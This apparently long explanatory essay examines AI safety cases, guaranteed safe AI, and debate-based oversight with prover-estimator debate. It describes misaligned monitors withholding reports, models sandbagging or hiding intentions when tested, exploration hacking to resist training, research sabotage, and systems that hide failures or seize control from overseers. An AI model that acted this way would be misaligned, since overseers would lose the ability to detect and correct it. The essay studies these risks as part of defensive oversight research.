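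AI safeguards can share flaws in many ways. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and withhold reports of another model's bad actions, so supervision fails along with training. A model that can recognize tests might hide its abilities in one evaluation and its intentions in another. Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments threaten every method in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. A developer who combines debate with a related method may therefore have no extra protection against them.

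Resolution's portfolio of research projects avoids part of this problem. Its founders accept that all of their projects could fail, and need only some to succeed. If one obstacle blocked every project, they would have no method, but they would probably know it, and they regard evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result. In a safety case, developers rely on the pooled arguments without knowing which of them hold, so a shared flaw can lead them to judge a dangerous system safe.

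How much pooling helps also depends on whether the system is working against the people who assess it. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* contrasts two worlds. In "Adversaria", capable AI systems find and exploit any gap in their oversight, and partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence. In "Basinland", alignment is difficult but no system is looking for the gaps, and partial solutions can add up. Irving doesn't know which world we live in, and notes that we could be in Basinland without knowing it. Multiplying the failure rates makes sense only in something like Basinland, since an adversary would look for a single flaw that defeats every argument.

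### What safety engineers find missing

Safety engineers have worked with imperfect arguments for decades, and some of them think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched so far. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced them in 1965. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the methods behind that success don't carry over to AI.

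They mainly criticize these cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. An engineer builds a safety case from the start of development and maintains it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are one part of the argument for its safety. Alignment safety cases tend to rest on testers finding nothing wrong with the finished model. They contain much less about earlier choices, such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data.

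Feakins and colleagues also find steps missing between claims and evidence. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. They think the list of hazards is too narrow, because some researchers count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This leaves it unclear when a known problem, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard the developer has to address.

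The last omission concerns residual risk, the risk left after the developer has done what it can. In established practice, a named risk owner decides whether to accept this risk or spend more on reducing it, and a hazard log records what the developer did about each hazard. Under British regulation, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues apply this to dangerous knowledge about weapons. A developer cannot remove all of that knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk.

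They offer a worked example of such a case but no evidence that it would have prevented a failure. They also acknowledge that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not suit systems as unpredictable as large AI models. The British test is also hard to apply when one possible outcome is the end of humanity, because even a negligible probability is then multiplied by a harm that they say appears infinite.

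Their criticism still identifies a weakness, since declaring an idealization usually doesn't make anyone responsible for the remaining risk. Bellare and Rogaway told users that replacing the oracle was a heuristic step, but nobody in particular had to decide whether that risk was acceptable or reconsider it when the evidence changed. A developer who assumes an ideal judge or an ideal training process could record how far the real one may fall short, who accepts that gap, and which test result would require a new decision.

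## The view that cryptography is the wrong model for alignment

While Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have borrowed too little from safety engineering, other critics think that alignment researchers have borrowed too much from cryptography. They argue that cryptographers know what they want to prove, choose what they build, and broadly agree on which part of a problem is hard, and that none of this holds for alignment. They add that in practice computer security depends at least as much on layered defenses and repairs as on proofs.

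### Nothing to reduce to

A reduction turns a successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a hard problem, so somebody first has to define a successful attack. This is easy for Lamport's signatures, where a forgery is a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. Alignment has no agreed definition of a successful attack, as Vaikuntanathan, who wants cryptographers to work on AI, acknowledges.

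A definition may not capture what people care about. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that a system is safe, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted, and an AGI at the same time.

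A simplified version of the argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. In it, a program *P* sends the AI system the question "Will *P* ever stop?" *P* runs forever if the system answers yes and stops if it gives any other reply. Both yes and no would be wrong, so a system that never makes a false claim has to decline to answer, and *P* then stops. A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly answer the question that the system cannot.

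The reasoning is valid, but few people would call an AI system unsafe because it once got a fact wrong. A system that makes no false claims could also do a lot of harm.

Cryptographers once lacked definitions too. Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, but Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali didn't give a satisfactory definition of secrecy for it until 1982. Under their definition, roughly, an eavesdropper can't efficiently work out anything from an encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it. So the lack of a definition of alignment today doesn't show that cryptography's method will never apply to AI. But secrecy concerns what programs can compute, while a definition of alignment also has to capture what people want.

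### Models that nobody designed

Cryptographers can change a scheme that they cannot prove secure. For instance, Vaikuntanathan presented a defence for image comparison that accepts only vectors of small whole numbers, partly because this restriction defeats an obvious attack. AI developers choose an architecture, the data and a training procedure, but training finds the weights, and nobody picks them to make a proof easier. Vaikuntanathan describes cryptography as adversarial and "theory first", and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic.

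The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro accept much of this objection. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose that powerful AI should run as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. They expect that this software will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would still do the learning, and other AI tools would then extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

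They don't expect this to reduce performance. Networks learn well because a training program can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. After training, that advantage no longer matters, and ordinary code could run the same algorithm just as fast. But nobody has yet rewritten a leading language model this way.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest leaving the network as it is and checking what it proposes. An untrusted AI would submit an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a small trusted program would check the proof. One existing proof checker is 300 lines of Python. Users wouldn't need to know anything about the network, so it wouldn't matter that nobody designed it. But somebody would have to define what counts as a safe action and describe the world in which the AI would act.

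### Soares on plans that leave out the hard part

Alignment researchers also disagree about what the central difficulty is. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed about a dozen research plans and concluded that at least nine either assumed the key problem away or hoped to avoid it.

Soares thinks the key problem is what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, and that its alignment will not carry over equally well. He compares this to human evolution, where natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people invented birth control once they became capable enough.

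One of the plans is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that developers could ask a system whether it was plotting to deceive them and correct it early. Soares asks how they would make the system truthful and keep it so through the sharp left turn. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that reliably turns as much matter as possible into diamond. A diamond is a specific arrangement of carbon atoms, whereas truthfulness depends on what the operators believe and on how the AI translates its own concepts into theirs. Nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed even at diamonds, so he thinks the plan amounts to wishing that somebody had solved the problem.

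One co-author replied that the truthfulness proposal was never an attempt to solve the hard part. The co-author argued that standards for truthful AI might leave society better prepared to deal with alignment later, and might attract talented people who would not otherwise work on it. The co-author did not yet see the hard part clearly and thought that working on it too early could waste effort, but denied having missed the point.

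Soares also discusses the plan to elicit a model's latent knowledge, for which Christiano and his colleagues devised the diamond-in-the-vault example. In Soares's version, developers train the reporter alongside the main system, and when its reports reveal that the main system has bad intentions, they remove those intentions with further training.

He sees two ways this could fail. The main system's new abilities may not come from training, just as most human technology comes from culture rather than genes, in which case more training might not remove the bad intentions quickly enough. The system may also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. A reporter that could interpret them would need to be very capable itself, and developers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

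Researchers at the Alignment Research Center disputed this description. They want a model to answer only the questions needed to judge whether an action has good consequences. They do not plan to ask it whether it is being deceptive, since it might not know. They also said that the method was not meant to solve the sharp left turn. Christiano added that he prefers to work on the hardest difficulties he can state concretely, and that he did not yet see the sharp left turn as one of them.

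These replies largely concede that neither plan addresses the problem Soares has in mind. The remaining dispute is whether that problem is real. His premise is hard to test, because he doesn't expect much more warning than researchers already have. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume nearly the opposite, that capabilities will grow without large jumps. Anyone whose safety argument depends on one of these assumptions should state which one.

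### Layers and repairs

A security proof can be correct and still leave users exposed. In 2005 researchers proved the security of the procedure by which a phone and a Wi-Fi router agree on an encryption key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker could still read much of the traffic. The attacker replayed one message, which made the phone reinstall the same key and reset a counter. The phone then encrypted different messages with the same stream of random-looking bits. The key itself stayed secret, which is what the proof had established.

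Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates. In the meantime, many passwords stayed safe because browsers and websites had added their own encryption. Many security practitioners conclude that any layer may fail, so they add others and fix faults quickly.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a reason not to rely on this alone. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade, with the help of a deeper theory of structures. But the paper recommends several layers of protection as well, including a monitor that watches a running system for signs that its designers' assumptions are wrong, and a backup that takes over if they are. Dalrymple and colleagues disagree with practitioners mostly about how much proof to add.

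Repair also depends on people noticing a failure while they can still fix it. Wi-Fi users could wait for an update, but developers might be unable to correct an AI system that hides its failures or takes control of the machines they would use to fix it.

### Provably safe AI as a test case

Dalrymple and colleagues use a method similar to cryptography's, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

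Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call proof the only path to controllable AGI. They rely partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

But the theorem shows only that the property fails in some situation consistent with the axioms, which may not be the real situation. A more dangerous problem arises when the axioms leave out something real, because a property can then have a valid proof and still fail.

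### What the world model would have to contain

The world model has to predict the effects of each output the AI might produce. It must also be detailed enough to express the specification. If the specification forbids harm to people, for example, the model has to represent people and the things that harm them. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where it can't be exact. It should also represent uncertainty, including uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability.

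They rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. At the bottom, developers have no explicit model, and their assumptions are implicit in the training data. Next comes a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Above that are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and then models proven to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, the specification holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed.

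People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, so they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all. For example, a company that wants to prove its delivery robot never hits anyone in a corridor might assume that people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The proof then covers everyone who walks, but not a child who runs at 4 metres per second. Raising the limit to 15 metres per second covers every runner, but the robot may then be unable to move at all without the risk of hitting someone.

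This makes the world model a different kind of idealized component from the random oracle. No hash function is a random oracle, but an assumption like "nobody in this corridor moves faster than 15 metres per second" could be true. If reality always stays within the range that the model allows, the guarantee carries over to the real robot. It is still unclear whether anyone can find a range that is wide enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful when the AI system deals with a whole society.

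Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a system that it proves safe is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε equal to one in 10,000, this gives about 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. Past accuracy may be a poor guide to it, because a system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find exactly the plans the model is wrong about.

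### Has the difficulty only moved?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the hard part is making the symbols match the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 percent to about 40.

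Biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system that checks whether the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. A multi-year project at Google that mapped one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

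Dickson adds that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of the buyer is the one the proof describes. A chatbot's users are even less able to check this, since they can't inspect the computer that answers them.

One commenter called this a straw man because the framework's examples include a far more modest goal, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving that doesn't require simulating the human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues propose both modest and ambitious versions, and Dickson's argument works against the ambitious one. The modest one doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from its list of pathogens.

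Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This answer is incomplete because the AI's own model might be accurate but impossible for people to audit. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might choose, not just the one working plan an attacker needs.

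Their better answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. A regulator can then challenge a claim such as "people move at no more than 15 metres per second", which would be difficult if the belief were implicit in millions of training examples. This is a good reason to write a world model down, but it isn't evidence that the model is correct.

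Omohundro replied to critics in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Critics often cite the halting problem, which shows that no procedure can verify every possible program. He answers that nobody needs to, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. He also thinks that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday life, and that engineers can build on it. Another commenter objected that someone who knew only those laws and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. In this view, scientists have to combine theory with observations at many levels, and a proof would have the same gaps between them.

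When another commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said his aim was narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, using software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. But while a programmer may be able to prove that a program meets its specification, it's much harder to prove that the program's apparently harmless requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the world model would have to include that other system and its bugs.

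### Where proofs have worked so far

Developers have made the most progress where the world model is small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers wrote formal proofs of its properties as they built it. This took enormous effort, but Omohundro predicted in 2024 that AI would soon produce such proofs quickly and with little effort.

The properties that programmers prove about software are usually narrow. One example is that a program has no buffer overflows, which are errors in which it writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. The specification has to define this kind of memory error, and the world model has to describe how the program runs. Both are short compared with what the broader proposals require:

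| Claim to prove | What the specification must define | What the world model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A program never causes a memory error | Memory errors | The programming language and the chip |
| A DNA synthesizer never makes a listed pathogen | A match with the list | The machine, and ways of tampering with it |
| A DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful | Harm to people | Human biology, and what people do with the product |
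| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Harm, including disputed cases | Its users, and the consequences of their actions |

Even the first row rests on an assumption about physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

The main public programme for guaranteed safe AI has also moved towards the top of the table. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it under the name Safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that ARIA would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use its mathematical tools and would broaden the tools instead. ARIA gave the speed of progress in frontier AI as the reason, and said its belief in the overall vision had not changed.

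ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, and now plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 framework, after almost three years in charge. He remains an adviser.

No one has yet demonstrated the ambitious version of guaranteed safe AI, and ARIA has chosen a field in which much of the relevant world is software, though it did not say that it had found world models impossible to build. A memory-safe program can still run a model that gives dangerous advice. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

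### Judging premises without a definition of alignment

Supporters of the cryptographic approach can reply that nobody needs a finished definition of alignment to be strict about assumptions. They can examine each premise of a safety argument separately, for instance with the eight questions adapted from cryptography.

This answers most of the objection about definitions. "Human graders confirm at least 95 percent of the security holes that we plant" can be tested even if no one can define alignment. A developer can also aim for a limited conclusion, such as that a model will not copy its weights to an outside computer. The developer would still have to explain why a collection of limited conclusions makes the whole system safe, and that requires at least a working definition of safety.

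The reply is weaker against the objection that nobody designs trained models. Developers can state a premise about a model as precisely as cryptographers state theirs, and outsiders can try to refute it. But if the premise fails, a developer may have to train another model without knowing whether the premise will hold for it, whereas a cryptographer can often redesign the scheme around a better premise.

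Soares's criticism is easier to assess when the premises are explicit. The argument for truthful AI would need a premise such as "the system remains truthful after its abilities outgrow its training", and readers could see that most of the difficulty lies in that premise. They would still not know how to make it true, or whether to expect a sharp left turn.

Practitioners who prefer layered defenses and repairs can use the same method, because it doesn't require proofs. Their approach assumes that the layers won't all fail together and that somebody will notice a failure in time to fix it. A company can test part of the second assumption by secretly planting faults in its own systems and measuring how long its staff take to find them.

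## A worked audit: where the difficulty sits in a debate-based safety case

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. They didn't think anyone could yet make a strong argument from it, but they listed its premises, so readers can examine them one at a time, and they marked where evidence was missing. This makes the sketch a good test for the eight questions and the four views.

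### Four key claims and two empty boxes

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it work for about 12 hours on something that would take people one or two weeks. They collect a kind of research paper, then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as invented data or a misleading experiment. (A second copy of the model only answers researchers' questions and would need its own safety argument.)

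The developer has to defend four key claims:

| Key claim | What has to hold | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Debaters with realistic computing power can play near equilibrium; training has settled down; it has settled on the right equilibrium | A proof for the first part and training curves for the second; the third needs an exploration guarantee, which nobody knows how to get |
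| 2. Near that equilibrium, the model is wrong in only a small share of cases | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an ideal computation, *M*; *M* gives true answers; small errors do not change them | A proof for the first part, theory and trial debates for the second, nothing for the third |
| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Debate training continues while the model works | A check that the developers set this up correctly |
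| 4. A model with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the model cannot take that many before the reset | Threat modelling and a calculation |

Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank for two claims. The first, which they call "mostly a hunch", is that exploration hacking is the main thing that could keep training from reaching the right equilibrium. The second is stability, the condition that small errors do not change the answers.

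### An ideal computation and a human oracle

Developers can't check directly whether the model's answers are true, so the sketch argues for the second key claim indirectly. It compares debate with *M*, a hypothetical full debate, too large to run in practice, in which judges rule on every line of argument. If *M* gives true answers and debate agrees with *M*, then debate gives true answers too.

If every claim splits into 12 sub-claims and the splitting continues for five levels, the judges have to answer 12⁵, or 248,832, small questions under *M*, but only one under debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes a similar reduction in the judge's work, measured by the number of bits of a debate that the judge has to read. This number need only grow with the logarithm of the size of the circuit that computes the answer, so a much larger problem adds little work for the judge.

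The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct answer as the one that a long computation, *M*, would reach with access to this oracle. Its theorems can therefore show that debate agrees with *M*, but not that the human judgements *M* uses are right.

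Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates. Systematic ones are more serious, because training rewards debaters who exploit them. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, discusses one source of such mistakes. The sketch depends on the premises that people make few systematic errors and that the AI model standing in for them during training imitates them faithfully. To support the first premise, it suggests trial debates and tests in mathematics, but these leave the usual doubt about whether the premise holds for questions that nobody can check.

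Irving proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose the judges are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. The remedy lets Bob overrule the judges on up to that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up whichever questions the judges got wrong, up to that share.

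The difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring how often judges are wrong. Judges might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask. But trained debaters could steer towards those unusual questions, and the judges could then be wrong every time. Irving raises this problem himself. Developers can see which questions the trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that the judges answer most of them correctly.

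One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little. But that second option only shows how many errors the method can guard against while staying useful, and doesn't measure how many the judges make. Another commenter suggested that all the judgements relevant to one question might make up less than ε of the total, in which case Bob could overrule all of them and defeat an honest Alice.

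AI models also may not be able to stand in for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases its title claim on experiments with ten scientific and technological discoveries. If this holds more widely, simulated judges differ from people in the ability to correct their judgments through debate, which debate relies on. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate does help weak AI judges reward the answers of stronger models. The evidence on simulated judges is mixed.

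*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which shares three of the sketch's four authors, raises a more basic problem. Methods such as debate assume that one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. In alignment research, a small question might be how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting up a problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are.

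### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even with perfect judges, debate can disagree with *M*, because a dishonest debater may hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose *x* is the product of two large secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that *x* is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

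Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false. To find it, Bob would have to narrow down the factors of *x*, and no publicly known method does that efficiently. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right. If she splits the range again at each level, he has a one in 100,000 chance of following the flaw through five levels. *M* would expose the flaw, because it follows every path.

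This is an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose in experiments with human debaters. An earlier debate design avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a judge could check, but this gives up much of the efficiency that makes debate attractive.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. She is the prover and he is the estimator. A debate goes like this:

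1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no. Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how the truth of one would affect the others.
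4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the original claim would then hold. If Bob's new estimates conflict with his old one in the direction Alice predicted, Bob on average pays Alice. If the conflict is in the other direction, Alice pays Bob.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with larger payments.
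6. When the claims are small enough, the judge decides the last one. The final payment depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict, and on whether Alice predicted the direction of his error.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a one-in-ten chance of containing a factor. If Alice bets that a certain range contains none, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. She therefore can't profit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find.

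The general version of this result is called soundness. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to roughly what her share of correct answers would give her, and the theorem bounds his computation in terms of hers. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy could distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates until that test no longer can. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so the final Bob is a program of limited size.

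Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, and the developers have to hope that training finds one.

The other result, completeness, is that an honest Alice earns a guaranteed payoff however powerful Bob is. It requires provability and stability. Provability means that Alice can correctly answer the original question and every sub-question in her argument.

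### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is stable with factor ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

Suppose a claim holds if more than half of 12 studies support it, and eight do. Bob claims that each supporting study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The conclusion falls only if at least two of the eight are wrong. The expected number of wrong studies is 0.08, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 0.08/2, or 4 percent. This bound is four times each study's chance of error, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps is less stable, because it fails if any step fails. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the proof's chance of failing can be as high as 12 percent, so ρ is 12.

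Stability lets an honest Alice catch a dishonest Bob. Suppose a claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of only 0.6, an error of 0.4. Because errors grow at most fourfold, he can stay consistent only by being wrong about at least one sub-claim by 0.1 or more. Alice picks that sub-claim. At the next level, he needs an error of only 0.025, and so on. The payments grow fourfold at each level so that a smaller error costs him just as much. With five levels, Bob gains 0.4/4,096 from the opening payment but loses at least 0.4/1,024 by the time the judge rules.

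If a correct argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat it with many small doubts. The method can't distinguish an unstable but valid argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This makes the method less useful but not less safe. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument, which tend to be unstable, and use debate for the rest.

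This reassurance depends on what the developers do. If too many questions lack a stable argument, training may settle on a model that often gives wrong answers. Alice's average payoff would then fall below what honest answers would earn, and the developers have to notice this and decide not to use the model. They can trust the payoff only if Bob is playing well, since a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice score highly.

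The first version of the main theorem was wrong. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the method in June 2025, and the early preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities. In effect, it considered only errors that move each sub-claim's probability by at most ε, whatever happens to the other sub-claims. The corrected definition limits the change in each sub-claim's marginal probability, which is its probability when nothing is known about the others.

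The difference matters when sub-claims fail together. In the example of the 12 studies, suppose each supporting study has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. Two or more are then wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time. But Bob could instead group the eight studies into four pairs and claim that each pair has a 1 percent chance of failing together, and that no two pairs ever fail at once. Each study's overall probability still moves by only 1 percent, yet the conclusion now fails 4 percent of the time. The old definition did not account for this kind of error, so it made arguments look more stable than they were.

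Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 revision contains the repaired proof. A developer who had relied on the first version would have listed a false theorem as proved. Beth Barnes, who ran the experiments with human debaters, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

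### What the equilibrium theorem demands

The main result for a safety case is an equilibrium theorem. It concerns a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. Take ρ = 4, five levels of splitting (*d* = 5) and ε = 0.01, which now serves as a general error allowance. An honest Alice earns at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹ = 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096

on questions where her argument is provable and stable, while the payment in the last round can be as large as 1. The theorem requires that neither debater could gain more than

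ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ = 0.01/4,096 ≈ 0.0000024

by switching strategy. Training must therefore come within about 2.4 millionths of equilibrium. Provability and stability may each fail on at most that share of questions, because one failure can cost Alice as much as she earns on thousands of other questions.

The proof compares two possible changes of strategy. Let γ be the share of questions that Alice gets wrong, and multiply all payoffs by 4,096 for convenience. If Alice switched to honesty, she would earn at least 1 − 2ε. She can't gain more than ε by switching, so she already earns at least 1 − 3ε. If Bob switched to the strategy from the soundness theorem, Alice would earn at most 1 − γ + ε. He can't gain more than ε either, so she now earns at most 1 − γ + 2ε. Together,

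1 − 3ε ≤ 1 − γ + 2ε,

so γ is at most 5ε, and at least 95 percent of Alice's answers are correct.

The bound on Bob's computing cost grows with one over the square of the required precision:

| ρ | Levels | Required precision | One over the precision squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 39 in a million | 6.6 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 5 | 2.4 in a million | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 10 | 2.4 in a billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
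| 12 | 5 | 3.3 in a billion | 8.9 × 10¹⁶ |

The theorem omits constants, so these figures show only how the computing Bob needs would grow, not the total amount. The bound also contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. For 12 sub-claims, that factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a trained Bob might need far less computing.

Stability also makes training more efficient. If Bob had to choose sub-claims at random, with 12 at each of five levels, developers might need about 12⁵, or 248,832, debates before he caught one flaw. With ρ = 4, the number needed for a useful training signal is on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024.

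### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium, but developers have to use whatever model their training produces. The sketch offers only weak evidence that training can get close enough to that equilibrium. Algorithms quickly find this kind of equilibrium in simple games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate between language models is not such a game.

Developers can see when further training brings little improvement. But a model can stop improving at a strategy that beats similar strategies and still may not be the best, or it can improve slowly for so long that nobody knows when to stop. Just measuring a gap of 2.4 millionths would take a very large number of debates.

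Exploration hacking would add a deliberate obstacle, for example if Bob knew a good counterargument but never used it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to resist reinforcement learning in this way can do so, though the researchers could detect the simple forms they tested.

An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the debaters are not passing over well-rewarded strategies. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for getting one, such as freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward then fell sharply, Bob's earlier training must have missed something. But if it didn't fall, Bob might still be avoiding a counterargument he had avoided before.

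Supporters of this research are optimistic because developers wouldn't have to define scheming or detect it in a model's thoughts. They would only have to show that no available strategy earns much more than the model's current one. Critics reply that a fully general guarantee would be almost as hard to achieve as alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password that the judge could check but nobody could guess. Ordinary exploration would never find it, so the guarantee would have to show that the model reveals anything it knows that the judge can verify. A weaker guarantee might be enough for a model of limited ability, but nobody has yet specified one.

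### From correct answers to limited harm

The last two key claims connect correct answers in training to safety in use. Developers keep training the model on the same debate reward during deployment, so its behaviour should not drift far. They use a research paper only if it passes every one of several debates about whether it contains false claims. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, so the argument depends on sabotage needing more errors than the model can make before the reset.

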